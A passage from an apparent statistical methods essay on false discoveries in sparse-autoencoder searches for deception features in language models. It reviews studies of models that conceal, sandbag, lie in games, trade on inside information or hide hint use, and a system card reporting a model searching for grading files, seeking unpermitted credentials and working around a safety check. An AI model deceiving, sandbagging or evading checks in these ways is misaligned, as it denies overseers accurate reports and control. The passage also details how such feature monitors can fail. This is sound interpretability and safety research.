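| The feature is more active in deceptive responses | An association test with a correction for multiple tests |
| It will flag deception in new situations | New kinds of lies, plus honest fiction, jokes and mistakes |
| The model has learned to represent deception | A comparison with randomised networks |
| The feature makes the model deceive | An intervention on the feature |

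### Why supporters of FDR control would still correct

Supporters of FDR control can accept all this evidence and still require a correction. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure only sorts p-values that the researcher already has, while random networks and interventions take extra computing and more design decisions. When its assumptions hold, it also guarantees a limit on the average share of chance findings. No comparable procedure limits the share of misnamed features. Most critics do not oppose correction. Méloux and colleagues count a missing correction as a failure in its own right, and Guo and colleagues used a correction.

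Whether chance findings are the main error depends on the cutoff. In the earlier search of 10,000 features, 100 have a real association with deception. We can assume that ablation would support 45% of these associations, as in the Pythia study. The true share for deception could be very different, but the comparison does not depend much on it.

| Search | Chance findings | Real association, no support from ablation | Real association, supported by ablation |
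|---|---|---|---|
| p below 0.20 | 1,980 | 41 | 34 |
| p below 0.05 | 495 | 28 | 22 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at q = 0.20, with 2.4 times the data | 10 | 22 | 18 |

Chance is the smaller problem only in the last row, where the researcher has already corrected for it and collected enough data. When a researcher loosens the cutoff to 0.20 so that something passes, chance findings outnumber all the others by more than 25 to 1. The critics' best examples, such as the deception probes, are single detectors with strong and repeatable associations, and a list of features with p-values between 0.05 and 0.20 is not comparable to them.

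Enkhbayar objects that intervening on features doesn't solve the problem of multiple tests, because when a researcher evaluates thousands of features, some can pass an ablation test by luck. The matched controls in the Pythia study gave some protection against this. When the researchers used one control per feature, about 2% of the controls passed (roughly 8 of 405), compared with 183 of the selected features, so chance can explain only a few of the successes. A study without such controls could apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the p-values from its ablations as easily as to those from correlations.

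## How published searches for deception features chose what to report

Several groups have published searches for features linked to deception or misalignment since 2025, and none reports loosening a cutoff from 0.05 to 0.20, which would fill a report with chance findings. Most chose their features without a p-value, by reading labels or by ranking features by the size of a difference. Chance can still affect their results, and readers often cannot tell how many features or analyses the researchers tried.

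### A search that used p-values

The concealment search on Llama 3.3 70B did use p-values, with a cutoff far below 0.05. James Hoffend, an independent researcher, ran the search and later published a follow-up, *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*. The search compared 3,573 concealing responses with 3,573 confessing ones on each of 65,536 features. The table compares the reported counts with the number expected by chance if every feature were null and active often enough for the test to work.

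| Cutoff | Expected by chance | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00000076 (Bonferroni) | 0.05 | 43 |
| 0.001 | 66 | 54 |
| 0.05 | 3,277 | no count given |
| 0.20 | 13,107 | no count given |

Only 54 features passed the 0.001 cutoff, fewer than chance alone should produce. The shortfall is among the weaker results, since 43 of the 54 also passed the stricter cutoff and only 11 fell between the two, where chance should have put about 66. This is probably because most of the 65,536 features were never or hardly ever active in these responses. A feature that is always zero has no p-value, and the published code treats it as failing. A feature that is active in only k responses, all of them concealing, has a t-statistic of at most about √k, so k must be at least 11 for p to fall below 0.001. If the 11 features between the cutoffs were all null, the search effectively tested about 11,000 features,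 and a cutoff of 0.20 would have let in roughly 2,200 by chance.

The search may also have found fewer active features because it averaged activations over each response before applying an SAE trained on single tokens. Hoffend acknowledges that this "may wash out sparsity". Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, measured how averaging affects an ordinary SAE for a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Its reconstruction error, as a share of the squared size of the activations, was 0.162 on single tokens and 0.355 on averages. An SAE they trained on averages had an error of 0.097. A t-test can still be valid on averaged input, but a feature may respond to something different in averages than in single tokens, so its usual name may not fit.

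With this much data, the choice of correction hardly matters. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would have reported between 43 and 53 features with q at either 0.05 or 0.20. Even at 0.20, the limit for the 54th p-value is about 0.00016, and one of the 54 features exceeds it with a p-value of 0.00063.

The published account lists feature 4028 among those that passed the Bonferroni correction, but gives its p-value as 0.00000447, about six times the cutoff, so the published code would not have printed it as significant. The code also counts differences in both directions, although the text describes all 43 features as more active in concealing responses.

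The search used unpaired tests, as Hoffend acknowledges in the follow-up, and this probably made it too strict. Two answers to the same prompt tend to share a topic, and a paired test removes the shared variation. If the correlation between the answers were 0.5, a feature with p = 0.0004 on the unpaired test would have p of about 0.0000006 on the paired one, and would pass.

### Controls and style in the concealment search

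In the first of the search's three controls, the author used about 57,000 pairs of responses from another dataset, where one response exploited the reward model's biases and the other didn't. The concealment features showed no difference between the two, with p-values above 0.5, so they don't simply respond to whichever answer the model's training favoured.

In the second, the author measured the whole conversation instead of the response alone, and the effect disappeared. The signal may be confined to the response, but the author also ran the search in at least two ways, and only one gave results. Counting both would double the family to 131,072 tests and halve the Bonferroni cutoff to 0.00000038. Feature 15266, with p = 0.000000395, would then narrowly fail, while the three other listed features that met the original cutoff would still pass. Readers can make this adjustment because the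 author disclosed the version that failed.

The third control ran the same texts through the original Llama, which had not been trained to conceal anything. The follow-up added two intermediate stages of the deceptive model's training. Each number below is the average activation in concealing responses minus the average in confessing ones.

| Feature | Original Llama | After reading about the biases | After training to exploit them | After training to resist questioning |
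|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33404 | about 0 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 53054 | 0.0200 | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 6725 | 0.0015 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 57634 | 0.0283 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

The texts are the same in every column, so the changes from left to right come from the model. Hoffend concludes that features 53054 and 6725, which the first post associated with deflecting questions, emerge only after the last stage. That fits feature 6725, but feature 53054 already showed half of its final difference in the original Llama, before any deceptive training. At least part of its link to concealment therefore probably comes from the wording of the answers.

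Both features look stylistic. Training a model to deflect questions could strengthen its response to stock phrases and praise without creating an internal signal for hiding something. Testing the features on honest answers that contain the same phrases would help to distinguish style from concealment. The author made no causal claim about any of the features and described their names as shorthand.

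### Choosing features by their labels

Other researchers start from the machine-written labels. One group studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. They became interested in a Llama 3.3 70B feature labelled "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage", and picked 15 features by hand from the same catalogue. The model answered 58.6% of 1,000 questions about hazardous knowledge correctly without sandbagging, and 15.6% when prompted to sandbag. The researchers then steered each feature at four strengths, for a total of 60 combinations.

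Some features related to evaluation or sandbagging recovered part of the lost accuracy. A feature for Japanese emoticons did too, and the researchers could not explain why. Without that unrelated feature, the partial recovery would have looked like good evidence that the labels were right. The researchers called their results ambiguous and did not claim statistical significance.

DeLeeuw and colleagues also chose features by label, and got a clearer negative result. They gave 38 models a transcript of a party game in which the model secretly leads the side opposing the other players. The transcript stops when those players ask the model which side it is on. All 38 models lied at least once. In a Gemma model, the only deception-related feature that activated reliably during these lies was one for "secrecy in interactions". In Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers steered more than 100 features labelled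 as related to deception, and none stopped the model from lying. Steering a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas, so the steering tool worked.

Testing 100 features makes a lucky success more likely, but they reported no successes, so the number of features tested does not weaken this result. They could still have missed small effects. For example, if they ran five trials per feature and one feature cut the rate of lying from 100% to 80%, the model would still have lied in all five trials about a third of the time. They ran between 2 and 30 trials per model in the main game and describe their findings as preliminary.

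### Ranking features by the size of a difference

DeLeeuw and colleagues ran a second search that ignored the labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts that invited it to trade on inside information, and sorted the responses into those that made the trade, those that only helped, and refusals. They then ranked about 65,000 features by the absolute difference in average activation between trades and refusals, with no significance test or correction. They reported clear patterns separating the two groups in heatmaps of the top features and in plots that grouped similar responses.

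A heatmap of the top features would show some separation even if the labels were random. Suppose all 65,000 features were unrelated to the labels and independent of each other, with normally distributed activations of equal variance. The top feature would still differ between the groups by about 0.7 standard deviations or more, because the researcher picked it for having the largest difference. Testing the top features on new prompts would have removed this effect.

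The top features also have labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". A response that makes a trade naturally contains more text about trading than a refusal does, so the difference may well be real but reveal little about ethics or deception. The researchers nevertheless suggest that the features capture "meaningful ethical decision-making patterns".

OpenAI researchers followed their ranking with an intervention. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied why a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong car advice, starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They worked with GPT-4o and an SAE with 2.1 million features, and selected features in three steps:

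1. They measured how much each feature's average activation on 44 prompts rose after the harmful training, averaged over nine misaligned copies of the model.
2. They took the 1,000 features with the largest rise and steered the original GPT-4o with each one.
3. They kept the 10 features that produced the most misaligned answers while no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

The researchers used no p-value cutoff in these steps. They used the ranking only to choose what to test next, much as geneticists use loose screens, and the other 990 features show what steering usually does. The scores of the final 10 are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept the best of 1,000. But steering the misaligned copies away from these features also made them behave better, which luck in the first test would not explain. One of the features, which the researchers call the "toxic persona",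 also distinguished misaligned models from normal ones.

### Comparing chosen features with random ones

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated this approach in four open models and added a direct comparison with random features. The SAEs each had 131,000 to 262,000 features. The researchers trained one copy of each model on subtly harmful advice and another on good advice in the same field, so that features for medicine or law would not stand out merely because the advice was about those subjects.

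The researchers listed the 200 features with the largest rise in each field. Most had no obvious connection with alignment and responded to things like conversation structure or particular tokens. They read the labels and chose about 30 features per model for steering. About 20% of these produced misaligned behaviour. Steering with the strongest, "Harmful Jailbreak Persona" in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of responses misaligned, compared with at most 35% after the harmful training.

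To see what steering does in general, they steered 50 random features from the same top-200 lists in each model. For each feature, they took the highest misalignment rate it reached with at most 10% of responses incoherent. The table gives the average of these rates across features.

| Model | Chosen by label | Random from the same lists |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
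| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

A permutation test, which compares the observed gap with the gaps found when the group labels are shuffled, gave p below 0.001. The comparison slightly favours the chosen features, because the researchers tried extra steering strengths on promising ones and scored each feature at its best strength. The gap is probably too large for this advantage to explain.

This result is more favourable to labels than the one from the lying game, but the searches had different targets, and Vetter and colleagues read labels only after narrowing the list to features that changed with harmful training. About four in five of their chosen features still failed. A feature's position in the ranking also did not predict how well steering worked. A stricter cutoff within the top 200 would therefore have shortened the list without improving it, though the ranking might still separate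 the top 200 from the rest.

*Believe it or Not* studied a model that had learned through further training to use hints without mentioning them in its written reasoning. Its accuracy was 98% with hints and 38% without them. The study names two features as "candidate hiding-circuit components" because they were active on every tested prompt after the training and on none before it. This pattern is very unlikely to be chance if there were many prompts. But the model could have learned other habits in the same training, such as a new answer format, and features for those habits could show the same pattern. A copy trained to use the hints openly would be a better comparison than the original model.

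### A control group made of other deception features

*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* also compares features with random groups, but draws those groups from its own list of deception features. Each of 100 prompts gave Qwen3-4B a secret word and told it that the word should stay hidden. The researchers counted a response as deceptive if it kept the secret, which is closer to following an instruction than to lying.

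The researchers traced which features influenced the output, starting from words such as "private" and "hidden", and noted those with labels about secrecy, concealment or negation. They kept a feature if steering it switched the model between keeping a secret and revealing it. The resulting list has 112 entries but only 108 distinct features, because three appear more than once. Only two entries have the word "deception" in their labels. The paper does not report how many features the researchers steered and rejected, so readers cannot work out how many would have passed the steering test by chance.

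The researchers then tested the ten features that occurred most often in the prompts against 100 groups of ten drawn from the rest of the list. Weakening the top ten made the model reveal the secret in every case where it had kept it. Strengthening them made it keep the secret in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, but made it reveal the secret in 50% of the cases where it had kept it. The second result is the opposite of the intended effect, and suggests that part of the effect of strong steering comes from disrupting the model.

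The comparison tests whether the ten most frequent features matter more than others on the list, but the steering method biased it in their favour. The researchers steered by adding or subtracting five times a feature's current activation, so a feature that was inactive on a prompt did not change. The top ten were active in 55–95% of the prompts, and the control features less often. Random features from outside the list, matched for how often they were active, would have been a fairer control.

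The paper reports p below 0.001 for this test, which used 100 control groups, and for a test of two features against 28 other pairs. It calls these empirical p-values, which depend on how many control groups do as well as the chosen one. The usual formula counts the chosen group as one of the possibilities, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/101 (about 0.01) with 100 controls and 1/29 (about 0.03) with 28. A p-value below 0.001 would need at least 1,000 controls. The results may still be significant at 0.05, but the paper greatly overstates the evidence against chance.

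### How a developer reports deception features

Developers also report such features in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described using SAE features to monitor the model during training. The company began with a list of concepts, including deception, reward hacking and unsafe behaviour, and found a feature for each by comparing texts with and without the concept. It later added features that stood out in individual transcripts.

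The system flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% compared with a calibration set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those where the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction. Anthropic staff reviewed the most worrying groups by hand. The card presents "a few examples (out of many more)". In one, a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched for files specifying how its task would be graded.

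This is a loose screen followed by a check, as defenders of loose cutoffs recommend. Any one feature has about a 1% chance of flagging an ordinary transcript. With 50 independent features, the chance that at least one flags it would be about 39%. The card does not give the number of features, or of transcripts flagged and removed, so readers cannot estimate how many flags were false. The false-flag rate matters little for the published examples, since anyone can read what the model did. But examples picked from a large pool cannot show how often the features correctly identify bad behaviour.

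Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic did provide a background rate. It used written summaries of activations, instead of SAE features, to look for signs that the model believed it was being tested. It found signs of this belief, stated or unstated, in 7.6% of the model's turns in safety tests, but in only 7 of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) in ordinary use inside the company. If all 7 were false alarms and the rate were the same in the tests, about 3% of the flagged test turns would be false alarms. Anthropic cautions that the rate could be higher in ordinary use with higher stakes. Even so, readers learn far more from the 0.3% rate than they would from a selection of examples.

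Anthropic also tested some features by steering. Strengthening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model less likely to search for passwords and other credentials it had no permission to use, often because it refused to continue. Weakening the feature also made the search less likely, but because the model no longer considered it. A correlation between the feature and the behaviour would not have revealed these effects. In a separate experiment on whether the model knew it was being tested, Anthropic steered with unrelated directions as a control, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving.

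The June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 reported that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. This claim was broader and less careful than the April card's conclusion about a similar case, in which features for secrecy and policy violation were active while the model worked around a safety check. Anthropic concluded that those features showed the model was circumventing the check, but not that it thought this was wrong.

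### Unreported searches and stated loose cutoffs

These searches differ widely in how they dealt with chance and in what they claimed.

| Search | Features searched | Selection | Check against chance | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment search | 65,536 | p-value | Bonferroni correction | Association only |
| Sandbagging study | 15 from a catalogue | Labels | Unrelated features | Ambiguous |
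| DeLeeuw and colleagues, lying game | More than 100 | Labels | Banana feature | Labelled features fail |
| DeLeeuw and colleagues, insider trading | About 65,000 | Largest difference | None | Features separate trades from refusals |
| Wang and colleagues | 2.1 million | Ranking, then steering | Second test in misaligned models | Features control misalignment |
| Vetter and colleagues | 131,000–262,000 per SAE | Ranking, labels, then steering | Random features | Some features cause misalignment |
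| *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* | No count given | Labels and steering | Other features on the list | Two features are central to deception |
| Anthropic, training monitor | No count given | Contrasting texts | Calibration set and review | Useful for monitoring |

None of these researchers used 0.20 as a cutoff. The concealment search came closest to loosening its cutoff, with a second list of features that had p below 0.01 and failed the Bonferroni correction but reappeared in repeated runs. The author kept this list separate to avoid overstating its significance. Readers can judge such a list by comparing it with chance, which would put about 110 of the roughly 11,000 active features below 0.01 in any one run.

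Published papers can't show how often researchers loosen a cutoff in private. Readers would fairly easily notice a cutoff raised to 0.20, because a p-value of 0.15 looks weak to anyone who knows the usual standard. An unreported search is harder to notice, because a researcher who tries five layers, or five ways of averaging activations, and publishes the one that works can still report p below 0.05. If the features have no real link to the behaviour, five independent tests at that cutoff have a 23% chance of producing at least one false positive, slightly more than a single test at 0.20. At a cutoff of 0.01, it takes 22 tests to reach about 20%.

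These studies involve many choices, including the layer, the labels, the steering strength and the features to drop, and few report every option the researchers tried. A rule against loose cutoffs would therefore miss the easiest way for these studies to produce false discoveries, which is to try many options and report only some of them.

Hoffend reported a null result in the follow-up to the concealment search, which tested whether the deceptive model adapts its answers more when told that a reward model, rather than a human reader, will prefer a certain style. The model adapted 80.0% of the time for reward models, 80.0% for peer reviewers and 78.4% for general readers, with 750 responses in each group. The smallest p-value was 0.57. Hoffend estimated that the test could have detected a difference of 4 to 5 percentage points, but at the usual 80% power, the smallest detectable difference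 is closer to 6.

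## Whether the error guarantees hold for model features

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) corrects for multiple tests, but its error guarantee requires valid p-values from tests that are independent or related in a suitable way. It also covers only the tests that the researcher enters. Searches through model features often break these conditions. Some violations have little effect, but others can fill a list with false features, however strict the correction looks.

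### Correlated features

SAE features are rarely independent. A response about a confidential email may activate features for secrecy, email and office life together. If one of them differs by chance between deceptive and honest responses, the others probably will too.

Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, proved that BH still controls the false discovery rate under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, when a null feature has a higher test statistic, the other features must not tend to have lower ones. If the statistics are normally distributed and the tests are one-sided, this condition holds when no null feature's statistic is negatively correlated with any other feature's.

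A search for deception features will usually fail this condition. Some features are negatively correlated. For example, a response that is mostly code usually contains little small talk. Researchers also tend to run two-sided tests, which look for features that are either more or less active in deceptive responses, and Benjamini and Yekutieli did not settle whether BH controls the false discovery rate for most of these tests. Simulations suggested that it does, and statisticians widely believed this for twenty years. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) then gave a counterexample, which the AI model GPT-5.6 Pro had found. In it, 96% of the hypotheses are null, and a shared random factor pushes the null statistics in one direction and the non-null statistics in the other. With q at 1%, the false discovery rate is above 1.04%.

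That is a very small excess. *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (2026) gives further examples, and Wei (2026), in *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence*, proved an upper limit. For two-sided tests with normally distributed statistics, however they are correlated,

FDR ≤ u × (1 + ln(1/u)), where u = 2.72 × q × m0/m,

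as long as u is below 1. If nearly all features are null, this limit is about 41% for q = 0.05 and 13% for q = 0.01. The true worst case may be much lower. In an example that Wei worked out with 200 tests, the FDR was slightly below q at 0.05 and only 0.3% above it at 0.005.

Benjamini and Yekutieli also gave a correction that works under any dependence at all. The researcher runs BH with q divided by

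1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

For 65,536 tests this sum is about 11.7, so a researcher who wants an FDR of 10% has to run BH at about 0.86%. The price depends on the strength of the evidence. In the concealment search, the corrected procedure at 0.05 would still have reported all 43 features. In the example with 10,000 features and 2.4 times the original data, it would cut the list at q = 0.20 from about 50 features to about 12. (A version of BH for e-values tolerates any dependence without this correction.)

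For a typical search with thousands of responses, correlation between features is therefore a weak reason to doubt BH's guarantee about the average share of false discoveries, but a much stronger reason to doubt that the share in any single list is close to that average.

### False positives that arrive in clusters

Suppose 1,000 null features form ten groups of 100 identical features. A cutoff of 0.05 would produce 50 false positives on average, the same as for 1,000 independent features. Most searches of independent features would produce between 35 and 65, but with the identical features, 60% of searches would produce none, 32% would produce 100 and the rest would produce 200 or more.

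BH exaggerates this pattern because each additional small p-value loosens its cutoff. A large enough cluster of null features can loosen the cutoff so much that the whole cluster passes.

Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, measured the effect in hundreds of thousands of datasets with no real differences between the groups. They simulated some and made others by shuffling the labels of real biological data. In DNA data with correlated sites, BH at q = 0.05 reported nothing in more than 95% of datasets, as it should. In the rest, it sometimes reported as many as 20% of the sites. In a smaller dataset of about 65 chemicals in urine, which are more strongly correlated, it sometimes reported about 85% of the chemicals.

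If features are strongly correlated, a list of 200 features linked to deception can consist entirely of flukes. Even when some features are real, the share of false ones can vary a lot from list to list. Mei and Jiang (2022), in *Asymptotic Uncertainty of False Discovery Proportion for Dependent t-Tests*, found that correlations too weak to change the expected share of false discoveries can still greatly change how much that share varies. Wei's results also imply that, for the same two-sided tests, the probability that at least a share x of a list is false is at most 2.72 × q/x. At q = 0.05, the chance that half or more of the list is false is at most about 27%.

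Kanduri and colleagues recommend the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction as a compromise, because it made these long false lists rarer and shorter while still finding a moderate share of the real effects. They also suggest repeating the analysis on many random shuffles of the labels. A safety researcher whose search flagged 200 features could do this in an afternoon. If 3% of the shuffled searches also produce lists of 200, the length of the original list is only modest evidence that any of its features is really linked to the behaviour.

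### Carlson's method for correlated features

The strength of the correlations can also be estimated from the data. Carlson (2025), in *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data*, does this in the November 2025 version of his method, which limits the probability of k or more false positives under any dependence between features. The researcher records whether each feature is active anywhere in each text and calculates a test statistic for every feature. The cutoff then comes from resampling:

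1. Multiply each text's deviations from the average by a random number, using the same number for every feature in that text. This imitates a study in which every feature is null but the correlations between features are unchanged.
2. Recalculate all the statistics and note the k-th largest.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times, and set the cutoff at the value that the k-th largest exceeds in only 5% of the repetitions.

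Carlson tried the method on 1,033 survey answers about why another person had joined a campaign against defunding the police. Two randomly assigned groups had seen slightly different tweets from that person. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, 12,005 features were active in at least one answer. With k = 1, which limits the chance of any false positive to 5%, the method found two features that differed between the groups. It found 11 with k = 5, which limits the chance of five or more false positives to 5%.

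The resampling made a large difference. Judging by the published test statistics, the Bonferroni correction would have found the same two features, and a cutoff five times looser would have found three. But seven of the 11 feature descriptions mention an article, as in "mentions of an article" and "article or report content". These seven features probably reflect one difference between the groups, so the 11 features amount to far fewer than 11 separate findings. A list of deception features may also contain fewer separate findings than features.

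Carlson also applied the method to 503 answers about the causes of inflation and reports 818 discoveries. These are much less informative, because the null hypothesis was that a feature never appears in such answers. A single appearance disproves that, and he had already removed the features that never appeared.

The method's guarantee holds only for small k, so it can't replace FDR control for a list of several hundred features. The method also assumes that the texts are independent of one another.

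### Tokens from one response are not separate samples

BH and Carlson's method both deal with correlations between features, which are the columns of the table. An ordinary t-test also assumes that the rows are independent, meaning that one row carries no information about the next. This assumption fails badly when the rows are tokens.

Paul Bogdan, who thinks interpretability researchers should aim for very small p-values, showed that activations from the same response are far from independent. He recorded a small reasoning model's activations at every token while it answered 50 multiple-choice questions, which gave more than 10,000 rows. He then trained a simple classifier to tell which of the 50 responses a token came from. It was right over 90% of the time on tokens it had not seen, compared with 2% for guessing.

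Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect deception, and puts some tokens of each response in the training set and others in the test set. The probe can learn to recognise the individual responses and memorise which were deceptive. It will then score well on the test but may fail on new responses.

The same problem makes p-values far too small. Suppose each response has n tokens, all with the same label, and a feature's activations on any two tokens from the same response have correlation r. The true variance of the difference between the group means is 1 + (n − 1) × r times what the t-test assumes. The table shows the result for 65,536 null features and 200 tokens per response.

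| Correlation between tokens, r | Null features with p below 0.05 | Null features that pass the Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.05 expected |
| 0.01 | 26% | about 280 |
| 0.1 | 67% | about 18,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which most researchers would ignore, produces hundreds of false features under the strictest common correction. BH and the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction would produce even more, since both assume the p-values are correct. This is probably the most dangerous condition for a valid search to break, and a p-value of 10⁻⁴⁰ may be a sign that it has been broken.

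Researchers can easily avoid this error by reducing each response to one row, either by averaging over its tokens or by taking a single token. The concealment search used averages, although these can blur what a feature responds to. Carlson avoids the blurring by recording whether a feature is active anywhere in the response, but a longer response gives a feature more chances to be active. If deceptive answers are longer than honest ones, many features will appear to track deception only because of the difference in length.

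A researcher training a probe should not split the tokens from one response between the training and test data. A researcher who shuffles labels should do so between whole responses.

Responses can depend on each other too. Ten answers to one prompt are not ten independent samples, and a hundred prompts written from one template may share a quirk that other templates lack. If all the deceptive responses come from five scenarios, a claim about deception in new scenarios rests on a sample of five, however many responses the researcher collected. In an analysis of 20 responses, each with thousands of data points, Bogdan calculated one correlation per response and reported that it was positive in 18 of the 20, which is much more informative than the tiny p-value that pooling all the points would have given.

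### Counting every test

A correction also has to cover all the tests. Suppose a researcher searches 65,536 features at each of four layers, pools the tokens in three ways and tries five definitions of deception. That makes 60 searches and 3,932,160 tests. The researcher corrects each search separately, with a 5% risk of any false positive, and publishes whichever search finds a feature. If no feature is actually linked to deception and the searches are independent, the risk that at least one search produces a false positive is about 95%. Searches of the same responses overlap, so the actual risk will be lower, but it can still be many times 5%.

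Counting every test lowers the Bonferroni cutoff from about 0.00000076 to 0.000000013, but the researcher needs only about 30% more responses to keep the same chance of finding a given feature.

FDR control is also less sensitive than Bonferroni to how a researcher divides tests into families. Benjamini and Yekutieli cite a disputed study of lead exposure in children, which measured 35 outcomes, divided into three groups. A method that limits the risk of any false positive found six harmful effects when applied to each group separately but only two when applied to all 35 outcomes together, while BH found nine both times. Generally, if BH controls the FDR within each of several large families, the FDR is also controlled across all of them combined, unless some families contain only null hypotheses.

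That exception may well apply to deception. Suppose no feature tracks four of the five definitions. Of the 48 searches that use those definitions, about five would still report findings at q = 0.10, all of them false. A reader who saw only one of those five results, rather than all 60, couldn't put it in context.

Lazic (2021), in *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives*, argues that corrections fail in most real research because the number of tests is unknown. Scientists choose which tests to correct together as a family, and can divide them into small families to make the correction less strict. If nothing passes, they can switch from limiting the risk of any false positive to limiting the FDR. They look at plots before deciding what to test, and try several analyses before settling on one. Other groups search the same public data, such as an Alzheimer's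 disease dataset used in more than 2,000 papers, and nobody counts the total number of tests. Lazic compares correcting for an unknown number of tests to solving y = 12/x without knowing x. He prefers to shrink the estimated effects towards zero, which depends less on the number of tests, though he admits that researchers cannot know the resulting error rate exactly in advance.

He is right that nobody can reconstruct the count afterwards, but model searches are easier to count than most experiments. Researchers run them with code, which can log every layer, pooling method and definition they try. They can also preregister the analysis by publishing the plan before seeing the results. Carlson suggests preregistering the SAE, the language model, the method for naming features and any rule for dropping some of them. Lazic accepts that preregistration helps, but warns that researchers can register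 the most lenient options or use wording too vague to constrain them.

A log also omits the tests a researcher would have run if a plot had looked different. Testing the chosen features on fresh responses solves this. Guo and colleagues similarly selected features on 7,063 prompts, applying BH separately within each task, then used 1,755 other prompts to measure the effects of interventions.

Correcting for an incomplete count of tests is much better than not correcting at all. If the true number of tests is 3.9 million, a researcher who corrects for 65,536 undercounts by a factor of 60, while one who makes no correction undercounts by a factor of 3.9 million.

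### Removing features before the tests

A researcher can legitimately reduce the number of tests by dropping unpromising features first. For null features, however, the measure used to drop them must be independent of the test statistic (Bourgon, Gentleman and Huber, 2010, *Independent filtering increases detection power for high-throughput experiments*). Otherwise the null features that remain will have smaller p-values than expected by chance.

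Breaking this rule can make every reported feature a false discovery. Suppose all 65,536 features are null, and a researcher keeps the 1,000 with the largest t-statistics for the difference between deceptive and honest responses. Their p-values will be at most about 0.015. If the researcher then applies BH at q = 0.05 to these 1,000 as though they were the whole family, all 1,000 will count as discoveries.

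Filters that ignore the labels are usually safe. Bourgon and colleagues proved that a feature's overall average or overall variance is independent of the ordinary t-statistic when the data are normal and the feature is null. SAE activations are far from normal, but a similar result covers the Wilcoxon test, which uses only the ranks of the activations. A few filters ignore the labels but are still not independent of the test statistic. For example, a researcher might sort the responses into two clusters by their activations and keep the features that differ most between the clusters. If the clusters match the deceptive and honest responses, this amounts to filtering by the test itself.

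A filter that preserves the error guarantee can still reduce the number of discoveries. In data on 12,625 genes from 79 leukaemia patients, removing the genes with the lowest variance increased discoveries by up to 50%. Removing those with the lowest average expression increased discoveries slightly at first, but reduced them substantially once more than a quarter of the genes were gone. Enkhbayar's filter, which keeps only the 512 most active features, could also lose discoveries.

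For SAE features, the number of responses in which a feature is active is a better filter. In the concealment search, a feature active in 20 or fewer responses could hardly have reached significance, so dropping such features would have lost almost no discoveries. If about 11,000 features had remained, the Bonferroni cutoff would have been six times as high, at about 0.0000045. The p-value of feature 4028, which the published account wrongly lists as significant, would have been almost exactly at that cutoff. The researcher has to choose the filter beforehand, because trying several and keeping the one that yields the most discoveries adds more uncounted tests.

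### Picking features from a corrected list

Suppose 100 features pass BH at q = 0.10. If the conditions hold, about 10 of them will be false on average. If a researcher then writes a paper about the five whose names sound most like deception, all five could be false, because the guarantee covers the average for the whole list, not a subset picked later.

Five features picked at random would include an average of 0.5 false ones, but that average may not hold when a researcher picks features by name. The real features on the list may mostly track apologies, length or formatting, which often differ between deceptive and honest answers. These features also raise the BH cutoff for the others, here to about 0.00015.

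A reader can roughly estimate how many features with worrying names would make the list by chance. If 2,000 of the 65,536 features have names that a researcher might connect with deception, and all 2,000 are null, about 0.3 of them should have a p-value below 0.00015. One such feature on the list would then be unremarkable, while five would be hard to explain by luck unless they were near-copies of each other. The reader has to interpret names as generously as the researcher did. If "Negation" and "Data privacy" qualify, the number may be far higher than 2,000.

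Picking by the size of the difference causes a similar problem. Bourgon and colleagues note that biologists often take a corrected list and pursue only the genes with large differences, and that the error rate among the remaining genes is not obvious.

A researcher who cares only about features with deception-related names can define that group before testing and apply BH within it. Otherwise, the researcher needs to test the five chosen features on fresh responses, with a cutoff of 0.01 for each to keep the risk of any false positive at 5%.

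## Whether a cutoff can be chosen after seeing the results

A researcher who finds nothing at 0.05 and moves to 0.20 can keep an error guarantee only if the test is designed to allow that change. Such a test requires stronger evidence for the same claim, and its guarantee differs from the usual one. The level, which is the error rate the researcher claims, can then differ from the p-value cutoff.

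There are good reasons to want the freedom to choose a cutoff after seeing the results. Readers usually can't check whether a researcher fixed the level in advance, and Koning adds that a result that misses a fixed level is much less likely to be published. Hemerik and Koning point out that most fields have one customary level, which protects them by leaving researchers nothing to choose. Searches for model features have no such custom. Enkhbayar used q = 0.1, while the concealment search used a Bonferroni correction at 0.05, so a researcher can cite a precedent for either.

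### A criterion for levels chosen later

Suppose that a feature is null and that the researcher picks a level a after seeing the data. Koning requires that

E[(1 if the feature is reported, otherwise 0) / a] ≤ 1.

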